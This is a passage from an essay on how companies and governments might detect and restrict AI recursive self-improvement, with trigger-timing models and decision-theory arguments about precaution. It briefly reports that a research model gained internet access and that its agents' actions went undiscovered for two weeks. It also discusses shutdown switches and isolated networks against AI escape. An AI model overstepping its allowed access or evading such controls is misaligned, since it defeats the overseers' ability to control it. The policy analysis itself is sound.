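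The company defines a doubled pace as two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings three times the training compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, the combined gain is 9-fold, and a year at double pace would bring an 81-fold gain. An earlier pace counts as a baseline only if it was sustained for at least three generations of models. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration, so a company that expected a single doubling and then a steady pace would not meet this condition.

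On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The earlier statement covered only that model, so it is compatible with the filing's assessment of where the research is heading.

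*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared three versions of the filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that it had already been late to identify one in the past. Companies list every risk their lawyers can think of in such filings, so the original warning is weak evidence. The addition is harder to dismiss because it describes a past failure, and Anthropic has more data about its own pace than anyone else does.

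Anthropic's declaration shows that a company can recognise a threshold before a clear trend exists. But the declaration came 118 days after 15 July, the date by which METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by then. So the declaration may have been four months late or slightly early, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell which.

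Outsiders also can't check the forecast behind the declaration. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when, and METR could not publish the company's forecasts. This would matter more if a declaration had serious consequences for the company, because the company could avoid them by forecasting slightly less acceleration.

### What the declaration changed

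Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to pause or slow its research. At this stage, it aims to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats or worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. It plans to do ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically, and write reports on the results for at least one outside expert to review. It also planned to get better at finding ways round its own safeguards than everyone in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find them.

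According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had already completed that last goal for its biological weapons safeguards on 6 October, five weeks before the declaration and almost three months ahead of schedule. A company can finish this kind of work before a trigger, but the work doesn't affect how fast the company's AI systems improve each other.

Anthropic has much stricter recommendations for the whole industry. At this threshold, it thinks a developer should be able to argue strongly that even a top-tier state couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing its models. Insiders up to the chief executive should be unable to misuse the models, and the models should be unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting these standards unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* summarises the company's unilateral commitment at this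 threshold as pursuing the relevant goals in its safety roadmap. Anthropic describes those goals as public targets it will grade itself against, not hard commitments.

The policy was stricter until February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. It dropped the promise because a careful developer that stopped alone would lose influence while the least careful set the pace. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *responsible scaling policy v3*, expected the change to upset some people but pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its policy. Earlier versions specified that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

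Anthropic's trigger is early, but it does not lead to a restriction. The declaration shows that a company can act on what it expects, which answers the objection that triggers must always wait for lagging data. It is not evidence that a limit would then constrain research in time, because no limit on AI-driven research took effect.

### How quickly one company can stop

OpenAI has better demonstrated how quickly a developer can act. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reported that frontier training now runs without live internet access. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds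 of a halt order.

These pauses show that a leading company can sometimes stop, but they were short, and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume. An unexpected internet connection is also easier to act on than a gradual speed-up. Once staff have found it, they don't need to estimate a trend or argue about a baseline, and the company can tell when it has fixed the fault. If a company paused because development was moving too fast, it would be less clear what it had to fix.

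The 35 seconds are counted from when somebody gives the order. In the July incident, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done. If it had taken another day to decide what to do, the shutdown would have made up about 0.003% of the total delay. Faster switches are useful against an AI system that is trying to escape, when seconds may matter, but they do little to speed up measurement or managers' debate over whether the evidence is strong enough.

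A company also has strong reasons to delay the order. As Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's October filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company describes recursive self-improvement as its core business plan and warns that it would lose to rivals without it. If that reading is right, a trigger that relied on Anthropic to stop voluntarily would require it to abandon its main plan on ambiguous evidence, just when the plan seemed to be working.

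### Why stopping every company takes longer

If one leading company stops by itself, it can delay the next advance by no more than its lead over its nearest rival. If it is three months ahead, the rival will make the advance about three months later. Anthropic wrote in June that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would accomplish much less than a joint pause because it would mainly change who was in front.

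Even a pause by several companies might not last. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by four months. If all closed developers stopped and open developers continued at their current pace, the open developers would catch up in about four months. They might take longer if they depend on learning from the closed models, but a lasting pause would eventually have to include them.

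Anthropic says it would expect to join a verified joint pause, which would require every company to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on the others. The companies would have to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. This is possible, but training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and the trust and inspection systems behind nuclear arms treaties took decades to build.

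Verification alone can keep two companies from running the self-improvement loop only if each would rather wait as long as the other waits. In that case they lack only trust, which inspections can provide. If each would rather run the loop even when the other waits, inspections could make matters worse by confirming to each company that its rival has stopped and that it could take the lead, so penalties would be needed as well. Anthropic's June statement is consistent with either case, since the company expects that it would join a verified pause but also calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous".

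It is hard to know which situation the companies are in. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) analyses whether to start the loop when another party faces the same choice, and argues that people lack clear frameworks for thinking about the loop's likely outcomes. A company that can't estimate the danger of running the loop can't easily tell whether waiting is in its interest, and is likely to misjudge its rival's interest too.

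*Pacing the Frontier*, a July open letter by AI company employees, is good evidence that some of the people closest to the work would welcome a way to slow down. It is also evidence that they didn't think the necessary tools existed yet.

### Laws and waiting periods

A government can impose rules and penalties on companies that would never accept limits voluntarily, but it needs time. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

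Most of the law would take effect 18 months after Congress passed it. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, a tenfold pace comes 17 months after full automation, so if Congress waited until full automation to pass the law, most of it would start too late. If Congress passed it now, the 18 months would run while people still directed the research, and after that the government would need only the time it takes to issue an order. The delay is therefore a reason to create the legal power early, but it doesn't by itself justify using the power early.

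Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed something between a trigger and a general pause, which he opposes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

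The 90-day wait would lengthen the generation time. It would apply to every much stronger model, without anyone first having to prove that progress was speeding up, so in that respect it is a mild early restriction. It would also give evaluators time to examine each model before it influenced its successor, although 90 days is less than the 16 weeks between Anthropic's July models and a public assessment. Evaluators already working inside the company might finish in time.

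A waiting period limits how often AI can improve itself, but not how much it improves each time. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four rounds of self-improvement a year. Software improvements currently double training efficiency about 2.7 times a year, so if each round brought one doubling, the pace could rise to only about 1.5 times today's. With a 60-day wait, it could reach about 2.3 times. But if each round brought three doublings, the pace could reach 4.5 times today's even with a 90-day wait.

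A company might also split a large improvement into several small ones, none of which counted as "much stronger". To prevent that, a regulator could compare each model with the last one that went through a full review, rather than with its immediate predecessor. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider limiting how much capabilities can increase within a given period, which would address both large jumps and many small steps. Such a limit would again depend on measuring capabilities well.

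Opposition to these proposals could lengthen the response time further. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. But David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Large companies could probably afford expensive testing more easily than small ones, so the charge is a reason to design the rules carefully, though it isn't evidence that the speed-up is harmless.

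### How early a trigger would have to be

The feedback model gives a rough idea of how the delays and the trigger fit together. Suppose people must not let progress pass ten times its pace at full automation. If the trigger is at g times that pace, the model leaves

T(1/g − 1/10)

months before the limit. Detection and response together have to fit into that time. If detection takes 4 months and response 6, the latest workable trigger solves

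T(1/g − 1/10) = 10

g is about 1.6 when T is 19 months and about 4 when T is 67 months. The table shows how the answer changes if detection still takes 4 months but the response is faster or slower.

| Response time | Latest trigger if T = 19 | Latest trigger if T = 67 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 3.2 times | 6.3 times |
| 6 months | 1.6 times | 4.0 times |
| 12 months | 1.06 times | 3.0 times |
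| 18 months | None | 2.3 times |

With a fast loop and an 18-month response, no trigger works in time, because the total delay of 22 months is longer than the period between full automation and the tenfold pace. A 12-month response would require a trigger at a 6% speed-up, which no evaluator could detect. With a slow loop, the trigger could be set at more than twice the original pace and still work in time for every response time in the table.

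Faster measurement alone helps only a little. If evaluators in the fast case halved their delay to 2 months and response still took 6, the latest trigger would rise from 1.6 to 1.9. Cutting the response time to almost nothing would raise it to 3.2.

The answer also depends on the pace at which the danger begins. If Davidson is right to worry about a threefold pace, the latest trigger for a total delay of 10 months falls to about 1.2-fold with the fast loop and 2.1-fold with the slow one. His twofold trigger would then work only if T were at least 60 months, or if people acted in much less than 10 months. Davidson avoids part of this problem by asking companies to commit to the pause beforehand, which removes most of the time needed to decide.

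These figures show how sensitive a trigger is to its assumptions and are not forecasts. Time in the model starts at full automation, which no company has reached. The model also measures growth in software quality, whereas METR tracked scores on a capability index. METR's doubling therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic has passed the 1.6 in the table. A trigger during partial automation could leave more time, because the feedback is weaker while people still do part of the work.

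It could also become necessary. If partial automation had already halved the first doubling time, T, to 9.5 months, progress would reach the tenfold pace within nine months of full automation. A 10-month delay would then rule out any trigger set at full automation. Supporters of early restriction can reasonably point to this case. Critics can answer that it requires both strong returns to research effort and no serious shortage of compute, and that no one has established either.

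### False alarms

An early trigger makes a real speed-up harder to tell from measurement error. Mowshowitz puts the range around METR's estimate of a doubled pace at about 1.3 to 3 times. If future measurements are equally uncertain, that range is a 95% interval, and errors are proportional to the true pace, then a true speed-up of 1.6 times could be measured as anywhere from about 1.05 to 2.4 times.

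To have a 95% chance of noticing a true speed-up of 1.6, evaluators would have to raise the alarm at a reading of about 1.1. But even if progress had not sped up at all, they would get a reading that high almost 30% of the time. Checking every two months would give them six chances a year of a false alarm. Successive checks would rely on many of the same tests and models, so their errors would probably be similar, and repeating the measurement would not reliably reveal the mistake.

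A trigger set at a fourfold speed-up is far easier to use. Evaluators could raise the alarm at a measured speed-up of 2.8 and still catch a true fourfold speed-up 95% of the time. A reading that high would almost never occur without any acceleration, and a true doubling would produce one only about 5% of the time. False alarms are therefore a minor problem if the loop is slow and a severe one if it is fast, and nobody knows which to expect.

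The harm from a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. A week of extra measurements would cause little disruption, whereas a worldwide halt would interrupt valuable research and might make people ignore the next warning. It therefore makes sense to set a lower threshold for modest measures than for stronger ones. Anthropic accepts in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

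Davidson's proposal already works a little like this. A company that saw three years' progress in 18 months would stop temporarily while it found out whether AI was responsible and whether the pace was likely to fall again. If a test of ability gave the warning but the company decided to continue, it would reconsider the decision every month for six months and choose a new test that would make it pause again. This limits the harm from a mistake, but it also gives a company that wants to continue several opportunities to explain the warning away.

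Graded responses work best when the early measures make the later ones quicker to carry out. At a low trigger, for instance, a regulator could place inspectors in the company and rehearse a shutdown. The company would lose little from a false alarm, and if the alarm was real, the regulator would already have the access and practice it needed for a stricter limit. That would reduce both M and R before the more dangerous stage.

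### Preparing limits in advance

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence about benefits and risks emerges. They reason that progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. Some legal, institutional and physical safeguards take years to build, so a government that waited for clear evidence before starting would not have them ready in time.

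Governments could start by requiring companies to file standard reports on how far they have automated their research and how fast they are progressing. They could also require companies to have outside evaluators test systems before using them internally, or place supervisors inside companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with its resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Such regular access would shorten the time needed to recognise a warning.

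Other preparations would speed up the response. Governments could work out with data centre operators how to pause particular AI research jobs without shutting down everything else. They could write emergency plans, run simulated crises and develop ways to verify compliance with an agreement. They could also require companies to test automated research systems on isolated networks, which would make it harder for a system to escape while people decided what to do.

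Those powers could be abused. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use a badly designed mechanism to slow research at every company except one it favoured. That would help the favoured company pull ahead when a lead is most valuable. To reduce this risk, a law could apply the same trigger to every company above a certain size, require published reasons for each order, and let a court review the order afterwards. A court hearing before the order would offer more protection but could delay the response by months.

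Somebody also has to decide when to activate the limit. If officials can weigh the evidence each time, companies will lobby them, which may slow the response. If the limit applies automatically when a measurement reaches a set threshold, nobody loses time arguing, but measurement errors can stop useful research. One compromise is an automatic limit that officials can lift after a review. The research would then stay paused while people argue over the evidence, which is usually when a trigger would otherwise fail.

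Supporters of early restriction would have the limit apply from the start. This would avoid the wait for a measurement and the debate over its reliability, but it would still require inspectors, verification and penalties, since a government can't enforce a ban on research it can't detect. A country that passed a ban would still have to build most of what Chan and colleagues recommend, and until then the ban would mainly restrict companies willing to obey it.

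## Irreversible harm and unequal regret as reasons to act first

A ban that only some companies would obey might still be worth having if the alternative is irreversible harm. The argument's fifth premise is that a runaway loop is permanent, whereas people can lift a restriction that proves unneeded. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, mostly for forests and the climate. They found good reasons to avoid irreversible steps, but also cases in which the same reasoning favours delaying precautions.

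### The value of keeping options open

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) described what economists now call the irreversibility effect. If one choice destroys future options and people expect to learn more, keeping those options open has extra value that a simple comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. Henry's example was a ring road round Paris that would permanently destroy public forests, but could still be built later if planners chose to wait.

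OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses a choice over two periods to show how to calculate the extra value. In a version with new numbers, a road would bring benefits of 20 in the first decade and 60 afterwards, or 80 in total. The forest is worth 10 in the first decade. After that, there is a 40% chance that scientists find something valuable in it, making it worth 150, and a 60% chance that it is worth only 10.

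On average the forest is worth 10 + 0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 10 = 76, less than the road's 80, so a planner who has to choose once and for all would build the road. But a planner who keeps the forest for a decade can find out what it is worth before deciding, then keep it if it is worth 150 or build the road and get the later benefit of 60 if it is worth 10. This plan is worth 10 + 0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 60 = 106, which is 26 more than the road. The difference is the quasi-option value, the gain from delaying an irreversible decision until better information arrives.

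The gain from keeping the forest depends on the planner learning more over time. If the planner would know no more in ten years than today, keeping the forest would be worth 76, and building now would be better.

A valuable opportunity to learn also doesn't justify delay by itself. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger 2014) separates the value of learning while the forest stands from the net value of keeping it, and uses the term quasi-option value only for the first. In the example, learning is worth 30 because it raises the value of keeping the forest from 76 to 106. If the road's benefits in the first decade were 50 instead of 20, learning would still be worth 30, but the road would be worth 110, more than the 106 from keeping the forest, so the planner should build it.

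To supporters of early restriction, unrestricted self-improvement is like the road, and people's present ability to intervene is like the forest. The word "wait" can cause confusion. In the forest example, waiting means not building the road yet, which corresponds to restricting the research, but people in the AI debate who want to wait for evidence usually mean that the research should continue in the meantime.

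The comparison is weakest on learning, because a planner can study a forest without cutting it down, but some of the best evidence on how fast AI can improve itself comes from letting AI do some of the research. A total ban would keep the options open but cut off some of the information that makes them valuable. A narrower restriction could exempt small, isolated experiments, such as Trammell's proposed test of how many AI agents can usefully work on one problem. Researchers could also continue to study how to control AI systems, and learning how to make self-improvement safe might be more valuable than measuring its speed.

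Some supporters don't expect such learning to help. Tam Hunt, a public policy lawyer, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argue in the magazine Nautilus that nobody can solve the problem of controlling AI that improves itself. They reason that people would have to explain and predict the system's choices and verify their predictions, which would require being about as intelligent as the system. If they are right, a pause can't teach developers how to build a safe version. The case for restriction would then rest on the size of the danger, and the restriction would have to be permanent, although they call for a pause while people consider what they are doing.

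Quasi-option value can also be small in practice. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation, but this mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests benefit people in other countries. Something similar is probably true of AI. Before adding a premium for flexibility, a government needs rough answers about how likely the danger is, how bad it would be and how much a restriction would help.

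### How likely the danger has to be

A simple model of the decision needs five quantities. Let p be the chance that the loop is explosive, and L the average loss if it is and nothing stops it. L is an average because an explosive loop might be harmless. Let C be the cost of restricting, e the chance that an early restriction prevents the loss, and s the chance that a restriction imposed after waiting for evidence still prevents it. The earlier condition M + R < D affects the decision through s, because a late restriction can work only if people recognise the danger and respond in time.

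The expected costs are:

| | Explosive loop | Mild loop |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | C + (1 − e)L | C |
| Wait for evidence | (1 − s)L | 0 |

Weighting each column by its probability gives an expected cost of C + p(1 − e)L for restricting and p(1 − s)L for waiting. Restricting is cheaper when

p · L · (e − s) > C

The left-hand side is the expected additional loss that early action prevents compared with a later limit. Dividing both sides by L(e − s) gives the lowest probability at which restriction is worthwhile. The table uses C = 2.

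| Situation | e | s | Required p if L = 100 | Required p if L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early restriction works well, waiting rarely does | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.3% | 0.33% |
| Both usually work | 0.8 | 0.7 | 20% | 2% |
| Rivals ignore the early restriction | 0.3 | 0.2 | 20% | 2% |
| Early restriction works no better than waiting | 0.3 | 0.3 | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

With L at 100, a government that thinks waiting would usually fail should restrict AI self-improvement if it sees at least a 4% chance of an explosive loop. If it thinks waiting would usually work, it should restrict only if that chance is above 20%. The threshold is also 20% if waiting would usually fail but an early restriction would too, because rivals would carry on regardless. A critic can therefore agree with supporters that late restrictions have almost no chance of working and still reject an early one.

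A larger loss lowers the required probability only if e is greater than s. If the two are equal, a restriction achieves nothing extra, however large the loss. If e is smaller than s, a larger loss strengthens the case against restricting. This could happen if an early national ban moved the research to less careful developers, while a visible acceleration later would have frightened every major government into a joint agreement. Supporters who answer every doubt by citing the size of the catastrophe leave out the comparison between e and s, which is the part of the calculation critics dispute most often.

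A better reply from supporters is that a government that restricts early can still tighten the limit when evidence arrives, so an early failure needn't be final. If the two attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − e)(1 − s). With e at 0.3 and s at 0.2, that chance is 44%, and the gap between restricting and waiting grows from 10 percentage points to 24. The required probability then falls from 20% to 8.3%. It also falls to 8.3% when e is 0.8 and s is 0.7. But the attempts would probably not be independent, since a rival that ignored the first limit might well ignore the second, so the required probability is likely between 8.3% and 20%.

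The model also leaves out the option of preparing now and restricting later. For example, a government might train inspectors and pass emergency powers at a cost of 0.5, raising s from 0.2 to 0.5. With L still at 100 and e at 0.8, preparation would be the best choice for p between 1.7% and 5%, and restriction would be best above that. In part of the 1.7% to 5% range, restriction comes out best in the original table only because the table omits preparation.

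Opinions about p differ widely. Many machine learning researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave even odds, which is well above every required value in the table. Someone who expects computing power to run short might put p at 1%, and published estimates of the returns to research effort are too imprecise to settle the matter.

### Deciding without probabilities

In 1951, the American statistician Leonard Savage discussed a rule, now called minimax regret, that needs no probabilities. The decision-maker works out the regret of each choice in each situation, meaning how much worse its outcome is than the best choice's would have been. They then pick the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest.

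Take the numbers most favourable to restriction, with L at 100, C at 2, e at 0.8 and s at 0.2. If the loop is explosive, restricting has an expected cost of 2 + 20 = 22 and waiting has an expected cost of 80. If it is mild, the costs are 2 and 0. The regrets are the differences:

| | Explosive loop | Mild loop | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait for evidence | 58 | 0 | 58 |

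Minimax regret therefore favours restriction by a wide margin, though the margin is smaller when waiting usually works. With s at 0.7, the largest regret is 8 for waiting and remains 2 for restricting. This formalises the common argument that people would rather discover they had been too careful than too late.

The rule gives the same recommendation whatever the probability of an explosive loop. If that probability were one in a million, restriction would prevent an expected loss of 0.00006 at a cost of 2, and the rule would still recommend it. In this model, it recommends restriction whenever L(e − s) is more than twice C. The ordinary rule does the same when p is 50%, so a government that uses minimax regret here is acting as if an explosion were as likely as not.

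The recommendation also depends on which situations the decision-maker includes. A critic could add one in which the current leader would handle the loop safely, but a restriction would let a reckless rival take the lead and cause the catastrophe. Restricting would then lead to a loss of 102 and waiting to a loss of 0, so the largest regret from restricting would rise from 2 to 102. Waiting would then be the better choice under the rule, however unlikely the added situation is.

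Adding an option that nobody should choose can change how the other options rank. Suppose that in the first two situations the government could also subsidise the research, which would bring a benefit of 60 if the loop is mild and a loss of 100 if it is explosive. Subsidising has a largest regret of 78, so it ranks last under the rule. But the missed benefit raises the largest regret of restricting to 62 and that of waiting to 60. Waiting now ranks above restricting, even though the outcomes of both are the same as before.

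Regret still matters despite these problems. When nobody can defend a precise probability, it is reasonable to consider how badly each choice could go wrong. But a government can also use what it knows about likelihoods, by asking whether restriction is the better choice across the whole range of probabilities that informed people defend. If that range were 5% to 50%, and restriction were the better choice at any probability above 3.3%, it would be better throughout the range. If the threshold were 20% instead, the answer would depend on the disputed estimates, and leaving them out of the decision rule would not settle the dispute.

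### Whether people could undo a restriction

The calculations so far have used a small C, partly because supporters expect people to lift a restriction that turns out to be unnecessary. A legislature can repeal a law, but several harmful effects of a restriction could continue after repeal.

Rules can become entrenched, because a new agency has reasons to protect its role and established companies may come to favor a rule that keeps out newcomers. Evidence for lifting the rule may also be hard to get, because no one can show that the loop would have been mild if no one is allowed to run it. Suppose a restriction costs 2 a year, with an even chance that the government lifts it after one year and an even chance that it lasts for ten. The expected cost is then 11 rather than 2. With L at 100, e at 0.8 and s at 0.2, the required probability rises from 3.3% to 18%.

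A restriction that expires unless legislators renew it, such as Khanna's proposed temporary ban, would be harder to entrench. But companies would know when to lobby hardest, and the restriction might lapse just as the danger grew.

A restriction could itself create a point of no return by concentrating power that is hard to take back. Chan and colleagues warn that a government might use a restriction to favour one company. That company could end up running the self-improvement loop with no competitors and be able to prevent anyone from changing the rules.

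A country or company that stops might permanently lose its lead. If the loop is mild, a one-year pause sets the developer back by roughly a year, and it may catch up, as trailing developers often do. If the loop is explosive, a rival that continues will progress faster each month. A lost lead is therefore hardest to regain in the situation that supporters of restriction fear most. They can answer that a lead is worth little if the leader can't control what it builds. That answer is strong if the main danger is loss of control, but much weaker if the main danger is a hostile government using powerful AI that works as intended.

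The least reversible harm from a restriction is the deaths that faster progress would have prevented. About 60 million people die each year. If a one-year restriction delayed medical advances that would have prevented 1% of those deaths, about 600,000 more people would die.

How much this matters to the decision depends on the size of the catastrophe. Suppose we count only deaths among people alive today and keep e − s at 0.6. If an explosive loop that nobody stopped would kill all eight billion of them, a restriction that led to 600,000 deaths would be worthwhile at a probability of about one in 8,000. If the loop would kill ten million, the required probability would be 10%. The restriction might also lead to far fewer than 600,000 deaths, because a limit on AI systems improving AI systems would leave doctors and biologists free to use existing systems. People who expect much more capable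 AI to cure most diseases would put the number higher.

Hunt and Yampolskiy write that "there's no hurry to develop superintelligence". People in good health can accept that more easily than someone with a disease that has no treatment. The claim also depends on the time gained being safe, which it may not be if rivals use it to catch up.

Unrestricted research can also become entrenched, even without an intelligence explosion, as Collingridge warned of technology in general. So the asymmetry that supporters describe is real in the extreme case, where failing to restrict research leads to permanent loss of control over AI or the death of everyone. In less extreme cases, both choices are partly reversible and differ in how hard they are to reverse.

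### When the prospect of learning favours waiting

Climate economists have studied decisions in which both action and delay are hard to undo. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) examines pollution that accumulates over time. People who expect to learn more might want to emit less today in case the damage proves permanent, but they might also want to spend less on pollution controls in case the damage proves small and they can't recover the money. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the pollution or the spending is harder to reverse.

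The same conflict arises with AI. In a hypothetical case, the loop has a 10% chance of being explosive, and people will learn within a year whether it is. A restriction causes a loss of 2 a year for up to ten years. As before, an uncontrolled explosive loop causes a loss of 100, which a restriction prevents 80% of the time. The government can restrict now, or wait a year and restrict only if the loop proves explosive. If it waits, an explosive loop has a probability q of passing the point of no return during that year.

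If the government can lift the restriction after a year, restricting now has an expected loss of 2 + 0.1 × (18 + 20) = 5.8. The 18 is the loss from keeping the restriction for nine more years, and the 20 is the expected loss from its possible failure. Waiting has an expected loss of 0.1 × [100q + 38(1 − q)], which equals 3.8 + 6.2q. Restricting now has the lower expected loss if q is above about 32%.

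If the government can't lift the restriction, restricting now causes a loss of 20 whether or not the loop is explosive, and the total expected loss is 22. The expected loss from waiting is at most 10, even if q is 100%. With these numbers, a government that expects good information within a year should not impose a restriction that it must keep for ten years. It might impose the same restriction if it could lift it, so a reliable way to end a restriction strengthens the case for starting one early.

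Narain modelled the choice between cutting greenhouse gases today and investing in cuts later, with an avoidable risk of catastrophe. The permanence of the gases affected the decision in the model more than the permanence of the investment. Supporters of early restriction can take some encouragement from this, but the result depends on early action being able to avert the catastrophe, which corresponds to a high e.

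The prospect of learning can change the decision even when nothing is strictly irreversible. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, compared two societies that consume a possibly toxic product, whose damage would grow with the total amount consumed. Both face the same risk today, but only one expects scientists to discover more about it. The question is whether that society should consume less now.

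Expecting to learn affects this choice in two opposite ways. The society can adjust its later consumption to what scientists find, so it will be better off on average and has less reason to sacrifice today. But it will also consume heavily after good news and cut back sharply after bad news. That makes its future less predictable, and a cautious society might save more in preparation.

Gollier and colleagues showed that learning justifies more precaution today only if the society's prudence is greater than twice its aversion to risk. If v is the value that people get from consumption, the measures are

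risk aversion A = −v″/v′ and prudence P = −v‴/v″

Risk aversion (A) measures how much people dislike a gamble, and prudence (P) measures how much more they save when the future gets riskier. In a standard formula for the utility function v, A is γ/x and P is (γ + 1)/x, where x is consumption and γ (gamma) is a constant, so P is greater than 2A only if γ is less than 1. Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100. If γ is above 1 and people can undo their choices, expecting to learn more later is a reason to consume more of the suspect product now.

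Irreversibility makes early precaution more attractive, but it doesn't always outweigh other effects. In a simulation with γ at 0.5, better information cut the best level of early consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 when the society could not reduce the accumulated stock faster than it decayed naturally. With γ at 2, better information sometimes lowered early consumption and sometimes raised it, even with that constraint. In a later chapter on the precautionary principle, Gollier and Treich concluded that, because of such competing effects, the advice to preserve flexibility under uncertainty has "a weak economic basis."

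These results concern how the prospect of learning should change today's precautions. A large enough expected loss can still justify precautions whatever the value of γ. The results apply best to harms that build up gradually. If people lose influence over AI little by little, as Kokotajlo thought possible, each month of unrestricted research is somewhat like another dose of a toxic product. If there is a sharp point of no return, the choice is closer to deciding whether to build a road through a forest, where the original irreversibility effect is better supported.

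### When precaution is reasonable

The best-known official version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration of 1992. It states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They still have to show that a measure is cost-effective.

Hunt and Yampolskiy favour a stronger version, which would require companies to prove that a product is safe before they deploy it. But a restriction can also do serious harm, and nobody can prove that it won't. Applying the same standard of proof to both choices would forbid both the research and the restriction. A usable principle must include a reason for treating one danger with more caution than the other.

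*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006), by the Harvard legal scholar Cass Sunstein, proposes two principles for regulators. When a harm is irreversible and they know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. When an outcome could be catastrophic, they should take special precautions against the worst case.

An option in this sense is something people pay for now so that they can act later. In AI policy, it could be the inspectors, emergency powers and shutdown procedures that Chan and colleagues recommend. A government could therefore follow Sunstein's principle for irreversible harm without restricting any research yet. But an option is worthless if it expires before anyone knows whether to use it. In that case, only a restriction already in force would preserve the ability to choose.

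Sunstein gives three reasons for extra care about catastrophes. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians delay action when the costs are immediate and the benefits come much later. In some cases, regulators can't assign probabilities to the outcomes.

The first of these reasons does not justify extra caution if a government has already included the whole loss in L, because that would count the same danger twice. The worry about politicians fits AI well, because companies would pay for a restriction immediately, while the public would never see any disaster it prevented. The absence of probabilities is harder to judge, because evidence on AI progress does not produce a reliable p but does rule out some extreme claims, such as that AI cannot speed up research at all.

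In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to identify when it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst case. He adapted three conditions from John Rawls. The first is that decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, or have good reason to discount the ones they have. The second is that they care relatively little about what they might gain by taking the risk, and the third is that the options they reject have unacceptable possible outcomes. Gardiner added that the outcomes under consideration must be realistic, not merely imaginable.

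AI self-improvement meets some of these conditions better than others. There are no reliable probabilities, as the wide ranges of estimates for the returns to research effort show. Those estimates also make an accelerating loop realistic, since most of the central ones that leave out a shortage of compute are above 1. A permanent loss of control over AI would clearly be unacceptable. It is less clear that people care little about the gains they would give up. Many would accept a restriction that delayed a richer and healthier world by only a few years, but those who died in the meantime would have lost a great deal. A permanent ban would be even harder to justify on this condition.

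A restriction might also fail, so its worst outcome is the same catastrophe plus the losses from restricting, which is 102 in the earlier numbers, compared with 100 for waiting. Applied strictly, a rule based only on worst cases would then favour waiting. Gardiner's conditions therefore support restriction most clearly if it would almost certainly work. A supporter who thinks it has only a 30% chance of working has to argue that it makes the catastrophe less likely, which reintroduces the probabilities that the rule leaves out.

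Other philosophers doubt that any single principle covers all reasonable caution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) challenges Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions about central cases, and argues that a handful of practices from navigation match them better. A navigator in fog can slow down, take more soundings or keep further from the shore, and it makes little sense to rank these as weaker or stronger forms of one rule. An AI policy could likewise combine a waiting period between models with frequent inspections and a ban on a few especially dangerous experiments. A government could then judge each measure by its own drawbacks and by how much it reduces the chance of the catastrophe.

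## The charge that acting early rests on a claim no evidence could refute

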